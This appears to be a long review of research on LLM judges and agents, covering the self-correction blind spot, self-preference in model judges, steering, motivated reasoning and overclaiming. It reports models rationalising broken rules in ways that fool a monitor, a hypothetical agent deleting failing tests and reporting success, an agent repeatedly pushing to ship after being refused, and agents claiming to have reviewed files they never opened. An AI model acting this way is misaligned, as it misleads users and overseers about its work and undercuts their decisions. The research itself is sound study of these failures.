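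Khullar and colleagues also showed models insecure patches in a new session and varied only the stated author. The prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, attributed it to another model, or named no author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions, so the researchers concluded that explicit attribution doesn't reliably cause the bias.

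Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a small but consistent effect in ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To avoid differences in writing style, they had each model pick 20 one-sentence story ingredients from a list of 200 instead of writing. Each model then rated its own and other models' selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The researchers paired selections that a model had rated about equally when they were unlabelled, then showed the model each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as another language model's.

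The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as the model's own. All ten models showed a difference in this direction. The selection's actual source had no significant effect.

Much of this difference comes from lower ratings for selections labelled as another model's, rather than from leniency. Compared with no label, the "own" label raised ratings by 0.15 points on average, while the "other" label lowered them by 0.28. GPT-5.5 scored selections labelled as its own about the same as unlabelled ones and scored those labelled as another model's lower. Claude Opus 4.7 scored its "own" selections higher and the "other" ones about the same as unlabelled ones.

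The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Half a point out of ten is about 5% of the scale, and the full difference Chae and colleagues found is about 7%. Thousands of ratings are enough to detect an effect of that size, but the effect is much smaller than the largest shifts Khullar and colleagues found when models rated actions from their own turn.

The label can also make a model stricter. In a second test, Chae and colleagues had another model rewrite research proposals in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judging model's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

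### Errors that models correct only for others

A related line of research asks whether a model corrects a mistake, without asking it for a rating. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply already begins with the statement that the answer is 3. The model then continues from there. Many models correct the user but leave the error in their own reply alone. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

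blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 99.7% when the error was the user's and 42.7% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

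Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is fairly small. On the hardest problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 38.2% and 8.0%, a difference of 30 points. Sonnet's difference was 57 points, but Haiku's blind spot was larger, at 79%.

Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted, and 448 harder problems with real errors from model-written solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that answered without extended reasoning. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, where negative means that they corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often.

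When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, from 64.5% to about 7%. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's reply, followed by "However" | 90% | 60% | 44% |
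| Model's reply, followed by "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |

Adding "Wait" also brought some models close to their reasoning versions. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 reached 90.2%, against 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it. Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned off rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, against 89.4% with reasoning on.

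These results show that the models were capable of correcting the errors, but not that "Wait" improves their judgement. Every item in the test contains an error, so a model that rejected everything it had written would do very well. Li and colleagues found that asking only "Are you sure?" led some models to abandon correct answers, and "Wait" could have the same effect. A fair test would also add "Wait" after correct answers and count how many the model changes.

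The formula can't measure the blind spot for mistakes that models make themselves. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, so their accuracy with the error in their own reply was zero by selection. Tsui therefore measured only how often each model got the answer right when its own error was returned in a user message, which was 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Tsui reasons that the models had the knowledge to catch at least this share of the errors. Some of these successes may be luck, since the model gets a second attempt at the problem. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the remaining errors, wherever those errors appeared.

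### Does it help to ask for a check?

The two versions in Tsui's test differ in more than the apparent author of the error. The model is expected to reply when the error is in the user's message, but it can simply stop when the error is at the end of its own reply. Tsui recognises that the design can't separate the effect of role from the effect of position in the conversation, so he makes no claim about authorship itself.

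Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating them by asking the model to check its reasoning in every version. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's earlier reasoning and kept the problems where it continued without correcting the claim. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any error. In some versions they also repeated the claim in a user message, in the output of a calculator tool or in a block of system text marked as memory. The table gives the share of 30 arithmetic problems on which each model explicitly rejected the claim.

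| Model | Claim only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77% | 93% | 93% |

The improvement was significant for every model in the table except gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model that already caught most of the errors. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning made Qwen2.5-72B reject it only 6.7 points more often, which could be chance, so repetition doesn't explain the improvement. Some of the benefit came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. Plain brackets around the repeated claim raised Qwen's rejection rate from 17% to 33%, and neutral tags raised it to 40%. The remaining 30 points came from presenting the claim as memory.

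Chen and colleagues counted only answers that named and rejected the false claim. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, and moving the claim made no significant difference to their final answers. The experiment therefore shows mainly that models are more willing to point out an error in outside text, which matters in a review. The effect on final answers was much larger in another test, which didn't specifically ask for an audit of the claim's source. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B could solve, it adopted a false claim 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source.

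Chen and colleagues also offer a different reading of Tsui's result with "Wait". When they put the claim in a user message, it worked at least as well alone as with "Wait" in front of it for nearly every model. GPT-4o's rate rose by 50 points without the word and by 20 with it. They conclude that the change of role matters and the word is incidental. But Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own reply, where the role didn't change, and it still worked, so the word and the change of role can evidently each prompt a correction.

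In both studies, the experimenters inserted the errors and found large effects. Khullar and colleagues also inserted work, but found that this usually had little effect on ratings. The results may differ because Khullar and colleagues pointed to a particular patch and asked for a score, whereas Tsui asked for nothing and Chen and colleagues asked for a general audit. A model may fail to raise an error in its earlier text and still judge that text fairly when someone points to it. Researchers could test this by asking Tsui's models directly whether the statement in their own reply is correct.

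### Two explanations of the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for models usually submit polished ones, so the data rarely shows a writer making a mistake and correcting it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in several training collections. In typical collections of instructions and answers, the median example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models write far more per example, which must explain part of this gap, and "But" often has nothing to do with correcting an error.

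If this explanation is right, training on examples of self-correction should shrink the blind spot, even when the examples concern other subjects. Tsui finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, over 98% of them from outside mathematics, and its blind spot on the test problems fell by 76%. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply, and fell from 65% to 56% when the error was in the user's message. Both changes shrink the blind spot, but most of the reduction came from the higher accuracy on errors in its own reply.

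Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models. Tsui took the average internal state when the error was in the model's reply and subtracted the average when it was in the user's message, which gave a direction representing the difference in role. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's internal state towards the user end of this direction raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to as much as 31%, while an equally large shift in a random direction had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the state along this direction, so the word seems to work in another way.

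Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. As a model writes, a small disturbance in its internal state at one step affects its state at the next. They represent the effect of each step by a matrix and multiply the matrices together. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it determines whether a disturbance grows or fades when the product acts on it repeatedly. Their theory predicts a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. It also predicts that a word such as "Wait" will restore self-correction if its relative effect on the state, κ, exceeds a threshold:

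κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The two predictions are inconsistent. When ρ is 1 or more, where the blind spot is supposed to occur, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which gives a threshold of −0.13. They concede that the threshold is vacuous in this range, yet they explain the success of "Wait" with a ρ of 0.95, at which their theory predicts no blind spot. The proof also draws the wrong conclusion from its algebra, which shows that κ must be below the threshold, not above it.

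The theory also misdescribes Tsui's experiment. Tsui inserted the errors in both the user's message and the model's reply as fixed text, and the model processed them through the same layers. The theory treats only the error in the user's message as fixed text, and treats the one in the reply as a disturbance that arises while the model writes.

The reported measurements are no more convincing. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models without any remedy, the same as Tsui's average for 14 models. But their figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. They attribute the two low figures to reinforcement learning. But one of those two models is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, so the training-data explanation predicts its small blind spot.

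## Do models prefer their own output, and how much of that preference is bias?

People use models as judges to rank other models, pick the better of two drafts and select training examples. Sometimes one candidate is the judge's own work. Self-preference means favouring that work over another's by more than its quality warrants. Unlike the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, it doesn't depend on how the conversation presents the work. The judge usually sees both texts in a new session, with no sign of who wrote them.

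A strong model may be right to prefer its own work, so researchers compare a judge's choices with reference verdicts from software tests, an answer key, human readers or a panel of uninvolved models. A judge's preference for its own work is justified only if the reference verdict agrees. In this invented example, a judge compares 100 of its own summaries with another model's. The last column shows what would happen if each choice were a coin flip.

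| Better summary, according to the reference | Pairs | Judge chooses its own | Coin chooses the judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's | 60 | 54 (justified) | 30 |
| The other model's | 40 | 20 (unjustified) | 20 |
| **Total** | 100 | 74 | 50 |

The judge chose its own summary 74 times, but only 60 of its summaries were better, so it overrated itself by 14 points. Its two kinds of error partly cancel out. It chose its own summary wrongly in half of the 40 pairs it should have lost, and failed to choose it in a tenth of the 60 it should have won:

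0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14

Several studies report only the unjustified rate, which is how often a judge chooses its own work when the other work is better. Here that rate is 50%. Choosing by coin flip would give the same rate without favouring either side, so a high unjustified rate can come from poor judgement alone.

### Recognition and familiarity

In the best-known early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare summaries of news articles. They found that models could recognise their own text, and that those that recognised it better also favoured it more. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), finetuning strengthened both the recognition and the preference. This suggested that recognition might cause the preference.

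Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that the cause is familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity describes how surprising a text is to a model. If the model assigns probabilities q₁ to qₙ to the n tokens of the text as it reads them, then

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is 1 for a text in which every token was certain, and 4 for one in which every token had a probability of 1/4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it tends to write tokens to which it assigns high probability. A judge that favours predictable text will therefore favour its own work even without recognising it, and it should favour another model's text just as much if that text is equally predictable.

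Both explanations apply only if models prefer their own output. Neither study's raw result shows whether they do, because a judge's errors on difficult questions can look like self-preference.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

A judge's preference for its own answer can be unjustified only when that answer was worse. This often happens on questions that are hard for the judge, so it may also struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by taking questions on which the judge's answer lost to a rival model's, and replacing the judge's answer with another model's answer that lost to the same rival answer. The judge then compares the substitute with the rival's answer, so the question is just as hard but neither answer is the judge's own.

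The measure of bias is the difference between two probabilities:

excess = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks a substitute losing answer)

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. The tasks included mathematics, programming, multiple-choice questions, translation and news summaries. The judges were mostly Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024 and 2025, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. The table shows a few of the judges, and its third column is calculated from the other two.

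| Judge and task | Picks its own losing answer | Picks a substitute losing answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
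| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, chose between answers about as a coin flip would. It picked its own worse answer half the time, which previously counted as strong self-preference, but it picked other models' worse answers just as often.

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but the reduction varied widely between judges. Roytburg and colleagues calculate a percentage reduction for each judge on each task. The reduction exceeds 100% when a judge favours its own losing answers less than the substitutes, and in the average this offsets the judges that still favour themselves. Of the 54 results, 28 remained statistically significant. The average reduction in those 28 was about 75%, which left roughly a quarter of the original effect.

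The remaining excess is concentrated in the larger models. On the multiple-choice questions, seven of 11 judges still showed a significant excess, and among the Qwen models it rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. However, larger models make fewer mistakes, so their figures are based on few items. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess in mathematics, for example, is based on only 20 wrong answers.

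Even this remainder may not involve any preference for the judge's own work. A judge that wrongly believes 7 × 13 is 93 will repeat that mistake when it judges. It will approve its own answer of 93 and may reject another model's answer of 81, even if it doesn't know who wrote either. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. They also tried using only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, since a weaker model's wrong answers may be easier to spot. The table shows the excess, averaged across mathematics, programming and multiple choice, for the three judges with the largest excess when all substitutes were used.

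| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 points | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

All three judges still favoured their own answer over another model's with the same conclusion, so a repeated mistake can't fully explain the preference. They must also have preferred something about how they had argued or written the answer. But the excess shrank when the substitutes came from models of similar ability. The standard errors in the last column are between 3 and 4 points, so only Qwen2.5-72B's excess is distinguishable from zero there. Roytburg and colleagues describe the three versions as consistent, but for these judges the size of the effect varies and only its general direction is consistent.

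The control can also hide self-preference. GPT-4 picked its own losing summaries far less often than the substitutes, which came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. But some summaries lose narrowly and others badly, and the newer models' losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. Panickssery and colleagues had reported self-preference on this same task, summarizing news. The new result is good evidence that their measure could not establish a bias, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 had none.

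To support the idea that uncertainty produces most of the effect, Roytburg and colleagues compared the entropy of the judge's votes, a measure of how undecided it is. For a judge that picks one of two answers with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Judges that were undecided about their own losing answers, as measured by entropy, were about equally undecided about the substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. But similar entropy can't show that a judge treats the two alike, because entropy is the same for p and 1 − p. If a judge picks its own answer 70% of the time but the substitute only 30% of the time, the entropy is 0.88 bits in both cases, even though the judge clearly prefers its own answer.

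They also tested an earlier claim that judges favour themselves less when they reason step by step before voting. They found the evidence limited and inconsistent, though their results look slightly more favourable to the claim. With reasoning, the excess was lower in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five on multiple choice. On mathematics, it rose for three of the five judges, from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison is rough because the number of items also changed between the two versions.

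### Checking work against a list of requirements

Judging work against a list of precise requirements, called a rubric, might leave less room for bias than choosing between two answers based on an overall impression. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had each of 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether its own work and that of the other 11 met each item on a rubric.

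Two of their three benchmarks have requirements that a program can check. In IFEval, a reply must follow instructions such as using no commas. In LiveCodeBench, the judge reads a program and decides whether it passes a particular test. Pombal and colleagues counted how often each judge approved something that had actually failed, then calculated

ratio = rate of wrong approvals for its own work ÷ average rate for unrelated models' work

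A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Unrelated models are those outside the judge's family (models in the same developer's series). The table gives results for some of the judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Approved its own failures | Approved unrelated models' failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
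| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

The ratio is useful for detecting a bias but is a poor guide to how much that bias will distort a ranking. GPT-5's ratio is 20, mostly because it rarely approves other models' failures. It failed only 337 of 5,685 tests and wrongly approved 128 of those failures. If it had approved its own failures at the same rate as other models', its score for itself would have been about 2 percentage points lower. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio is only 1.3, but the same calculation lowers its score for itself by about 7 points because it failed far more tests.

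GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, since strong programmers make subtler mistakes. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. This is similar to Roytburg and colleagues' control, since the judge sees different authors' failures on the same test. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to approve its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as likely as gpt-oss-120B's, and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3-235B's.

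This is the strongest evidence here that something beyond difficulty is involved, but it doesn't rule out a repeated mistake. If GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program, it may misunderstand it in the same way as a judge, and then its own program will look right and Claude's will look wrong. The reported intervals are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if each test were independent, while one misunderstanding can fail many of the roughly 32 tests for a problem.

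The effect was small on IFEval. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.5 is based on seven wrong approvals.

The third benchmark, HealthBench, contains medical conversations and requirements that doctors wrote, some about matters of opinion such as tone. No program can check these requirements, so the reference verdict was a majority vote of a panel of five models. Six judges were significantly too generous to themselves compared with unrelated models, but four were significantly too strict. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The panel was drawn from the same 12 models and includes one from every family, so it may share some of the biases it is meant to reveal. When the researchers removed each judge's own family from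 the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Pombal and colleagues then used these ratios to test the proposed causes. They split the outputs by length, perplexity, and whether the judge labeled them as its own.

| Outputs compared | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of the judge's own | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of the judge's own | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
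| Quarter with the lowest perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Judge recognised its own output | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Judge did not recognise its own output | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Self-preference tends to be stronger for longer responses on HealthBench and especially on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. The rows on perplexity and recognition cover only the nine models with public weights, so they leave out GPT-5 and the Claude models.

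If familiarity fully explained the preference, the ratio should be close to 1 when a judge compares its own work with other equally predictable work. On LiveCodeBench it was 1.48, which counts against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation. The comparison is imprecise because a judge's own programs are probably still the most predictable within the lowest quarter. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

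The results divide more clearly by whether the judge recognises its own work. On LiveCodeBench, judges were too generous to programs they recognised as their own and too strict with those they didn't. This fits Panickssery and colleagues' explanation that recognition causes the preference. But a judge may instead guess that it wrote whatever looks correct to it. It would then approve the program and claim it for the same reason, and recognition would not cause the approval.

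Precise requirements seem to reduce self-preference. On IFEval, judges favoured their own outputs much more when choosing between two outputs than when checking requirements or giving an overall score. Using the majority verdict of five judges from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4, but didn't remove the bias.

### Comparing a judge with unrelated judges

Another way to isolate self-preference is to test whether a judge rates its own work higher than other judges rate it. If every judge prefers long answers and one of them also writes long answers, that judge will favour its own work. But the other judges will favour it too, so the preference is not evidence that the judge favours the work because it wrote it.

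Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, used this approach with 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Human annotators chose the better response in each pair, or declared a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers then paired judges with response writers from the same family. For each pairing, they measured how much more the judge favoured that writer than the annotators did, and subtracted the same figure for six control judges from other families:

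self-preference = (judge − humans) − (control judges − humans)

The result was positive in nine of 12 pairings, ranging from 5.2 to 11.0 points. It averaged 5.7 points for overall quality, 5.3 for naturalness and 1.7 for safety, where annotators called most pairs a tie.

Only two of the pairings test a model on its own responses, and their results conflict. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own by 10.0 points, while Llama-3.3-70B underrated its own by 3.2. The other pairings test whether a model favours responses from its own family, and those results are also inconsistent. GPT-5 favoured the responses of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 11.0 points, but GPT-4o-mini rated them 7.0 points lower than the controls did. Judges may favour the style of some related models, but these results don't support a general preference for their own family.

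If everybody judges the same pairs, the human verdicts also cancel out of the formula, leaving only the difference between the judge and the control judges. Suppose annotators favour a writer 60% of the time, the control judges 50% and the related judge 58%. The judge's self-preference is then −2 − (−10) = 8 points, although it favours the writer slightly less than the annotators do and is closer to them than the controls are. Mikhailov and colleagues interpret a positive result as meaning that the judge favours the writer more than both humans and control judges do, but it shows only that the judge favours the writer more than the control judges do.

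The choice of control judges therefore matters, and two of the six were unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same verdict only 31% of the time and Phi-4-mini only 42%. Judges this inconsistent pull the control average towards no preference, so if a writer is actually good, a competent related judge will appear to favour it too much. Repeating the calculation with only the more consistent controls would show how large this effect is.

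### Steering the judge away from itself

Self-preference may be removable without retraining if it has a recognisable trace inside the model. Barzdukas and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They used the majority choice of three models from other families as the reference verdict.

The researchers used activation steering, which Tsui used to shift a model's internal state so that it corrected more of its own errors. The shift comes from adding a steering vector to the internal state. In the simpler version, the researchers took Llama's average internal state when it made an unbiased choice and subtracted the average when it wrongly chose its own summary. They then added a small multiple of this vector while Llama judged new pairs. In the other version, they started with a few strongly biased examples and adjusted a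 vector step by step until adding it made Llama likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary in those examples.

A good method would reverse every unjustified preference and leave correct choices unchanged. The table shows what share of each kind of choice changed when the prompt hid the authors and when it named them. For comparison, the last row gives the result of a trivial rule.

| Method | Unjustified preferences reversed | Justified preferences reversed | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary reversed |
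|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Finetuning on the reference verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Never choose its own summary | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Steering reversed up to 97% of unjustified preferences, but the averaged vectors reversed nearly as many justified ones. Their results are close to those of a judge that never chooses its own summary, because they mostly made Llama reject its own. The adjusted vector with hidden authors reversed fewer justified preferences, but it still reversed about half of all the correct choices. Finetuning corrected only half of the unjustified preferences, but the finetuned model distinguished them from justified ones much better.

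Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference, but it reversed none of the unjustified choices. With this prompt, their table lists 100% for justified preferences and 88% for correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary. These figures may be the shares of choices that stayed the same, because if they were reversals, the warning would have overturned nearly every correct verdict and no incorrect one.

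Another problem is that many of the preferences that steering reversed may have been reasonable. The researchers checked 283 of the reference panel's verdicts by hand and agreed with 80% of them overall, but with only 44% of those that judged GPT-3.5's summary better and so classed Llama's preference as unjustified. Low agreement is expected in this group because it includes only cases where Llama and the panel disagree, which happens most often when the two summaries are about equally good or the panel is wrong.

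## Does the drive to finish a task distort a model's judgement of it?

When an agent makes a judgement in the middle of a task, the verdict determines how much work it has left. If it decides its work is good enough, it can stop, and if it decides a test is broken, it no longer has to pass that test. By contrast, a judge comparing two finished texts has the same amount of work left whichever one it chooses.

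Suppose a user asks an agent to make all 40 tests of a program pass, and three still fail after an hour. The agent decides that those three are out of date, deletes them and reports success. It has taken a task-driven shortcut if it accepted a weaker version of the task, or decided that an obstacle or rule did not apply, because that let it finish. This reason is hard to establish, since the tests may really be out of date, in which case deleting them is good judgement. A "drive" to finish here means only that training has made the model more likely to produce outputs that complete a task.

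O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship, So I Asked It Why* gives a mild example. The agent coordinating a software project proposed releasing the program as it was and moving the remaining fixes to the next version. Nobody had planned a next version, and the agreed plan was to defer nothing. The developer said no, but the agent made the same proposal in a new form every few days.

Anthropic addresses this kind of reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and is also used to train them. The document warns that Claude "may convince itself that some unusual action is justified" through a series of plausible-looking steps. The warning is about drastic action, such as reporting a suspected fraud on its own initiative, but an agent can convince itself to disregard a failing test in the same way. Elsewhere Anthropic lists helping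 with "a watered-down version of the task" without telling the user why as a fault, and asks Claude to make clear where it is not helping fully. By this standard, the agent may do less than the user asked if it says so.

### Reasoning that justifies breaking a rule

Motivated reasoning means arguing for a conclusion favoured in advance instead of testing it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced it by giving models instructions that conflicted with their training. They trained five versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model, to write out their reasoning before answering. They rewarded one version for complying with harmful requests. The other four gave advice, and each learned to recommend a different option: a certain, middling payoff over a gamble, the gamble over the certain payoff, a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, or the larger, later payoff over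 the smaller one.

In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 replies to every training request, and the researchers used the highest-scoring replies as examples to follow and the lowest-scoring ones as examples to avoid. The scores depended on the answer and its format, so they did not directly reward any particular way of reasoning. The researchers then gave each version of the model about 60 new requests and written principles that required the opposite of what it had learned.

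As training went on, all five versions followed the principles less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded their reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the grades rose in every setting. One version reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and raise awareness of racism. Another was told to choose the greatest long-term benefit but recommended the immediate payoff, partly because "I may not even need it in a year". Such reasoning also made a small monitoring model more likely to approve answers that broke the principles.

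The opposite pairs show that the arguments can't all come from one weakly worded set of principles. A version trained to be cautious produced reasons to set aside a rule that favoured risk, and a version trained to take risks did the same with a rule that favoured caution.

The grades are harder to interpret. The grader had access to what the principles required, so it may have marked reasoning as motivated simply because the reasoning was heading for a violation. One of the researchers rated 50 examples and came within a point of the grader on 46 of them, but a human who knows the rule can make the same mistake. A better check would be to remove the recommendation and everything after it before grading the reasoning.

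The prompts may also have encouraged rationalisation. In the four advice settings, the model had to say which answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which could lead it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll removed that first step, compliance was higher on average, but in most settings it still fell during training, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment once, on one model family.

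Only the version trained to comply with harmful requests learned to do anything like finishing what the user asks. The other four learned preferences about money and risk. The experiment shows that rewarding an outcome can distort the reasoning that leads to it, but not whether ordinary training on long tasks does the same.

### Reports on files the agent never opened

Overclaiming means reporting more work or more success than was achieved. It is easier to measure than motivated reasoning because an agent's tool calls leave a record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used five review tasks that each ended in a short written report, and planted one to four defects in each set of files.

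| Task | Files | Length in tokens | Share of the smallest context window tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 3.5% |
| Review the security of a company's infrastructure | 100 | 53,616 | 10.7% |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 99,792 | 20.0% |
| Plan a software team's next block of work | 519 | 133,374 | 26.7% |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 76.2% |

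To find out which files an agent had opened, the researchers searched the tool outputs for lines unique to each file. They counted a file as touched if they found even one such line, which is generous because a file could have several hundred lines. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of touched and untouched files. It labelled each incomplete review an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an overclaim if the agent claimed to have fully read files it never touched, and an omission if the agent did neither.

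Across 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents left at least one file untouched in 774, or 68%. Of those 774 reports, 409 (53%) were overclaims, 213 (28%) were omissions and 152 (20%) were admissions. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. The overclaims are better evidence than the omissions, because a one-page report may leave out how many files the agent opened for lack of space, although the prompts did ask how the agent had scoped its review. The mix varies widely between models. Grok-4.6 said nothing about the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews and made a false claim in eight. Opus 5 had no omissions, but it made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews.

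A separate experiment tested six of the models with and without subagents, which are additional sessions that the main agent starts to do part of its work. Each model did 100 reviews in which it was not allowed to use subagents and 100 in which it had to give them substantial parts of the review.

| Model | Incomplete when working alone | Gap not disclosed | Incomplete with subagents | Gap not disclosed |
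|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 45 (61%) | 57 | 48 (84%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 21 (75%) | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | 37 (65%) | 22 | 22 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61 | 58 (95%) | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75 | 70 (93%) | 64 | 64 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 45 (96%) | 24 | 24 (100%) |
| **All six** | **342** | **276 (81%)** | **195** | **183 (94%)** |

With subagents, between 83% (five out of six) and 100% of the incomplete reviews did not disclose their gaps.

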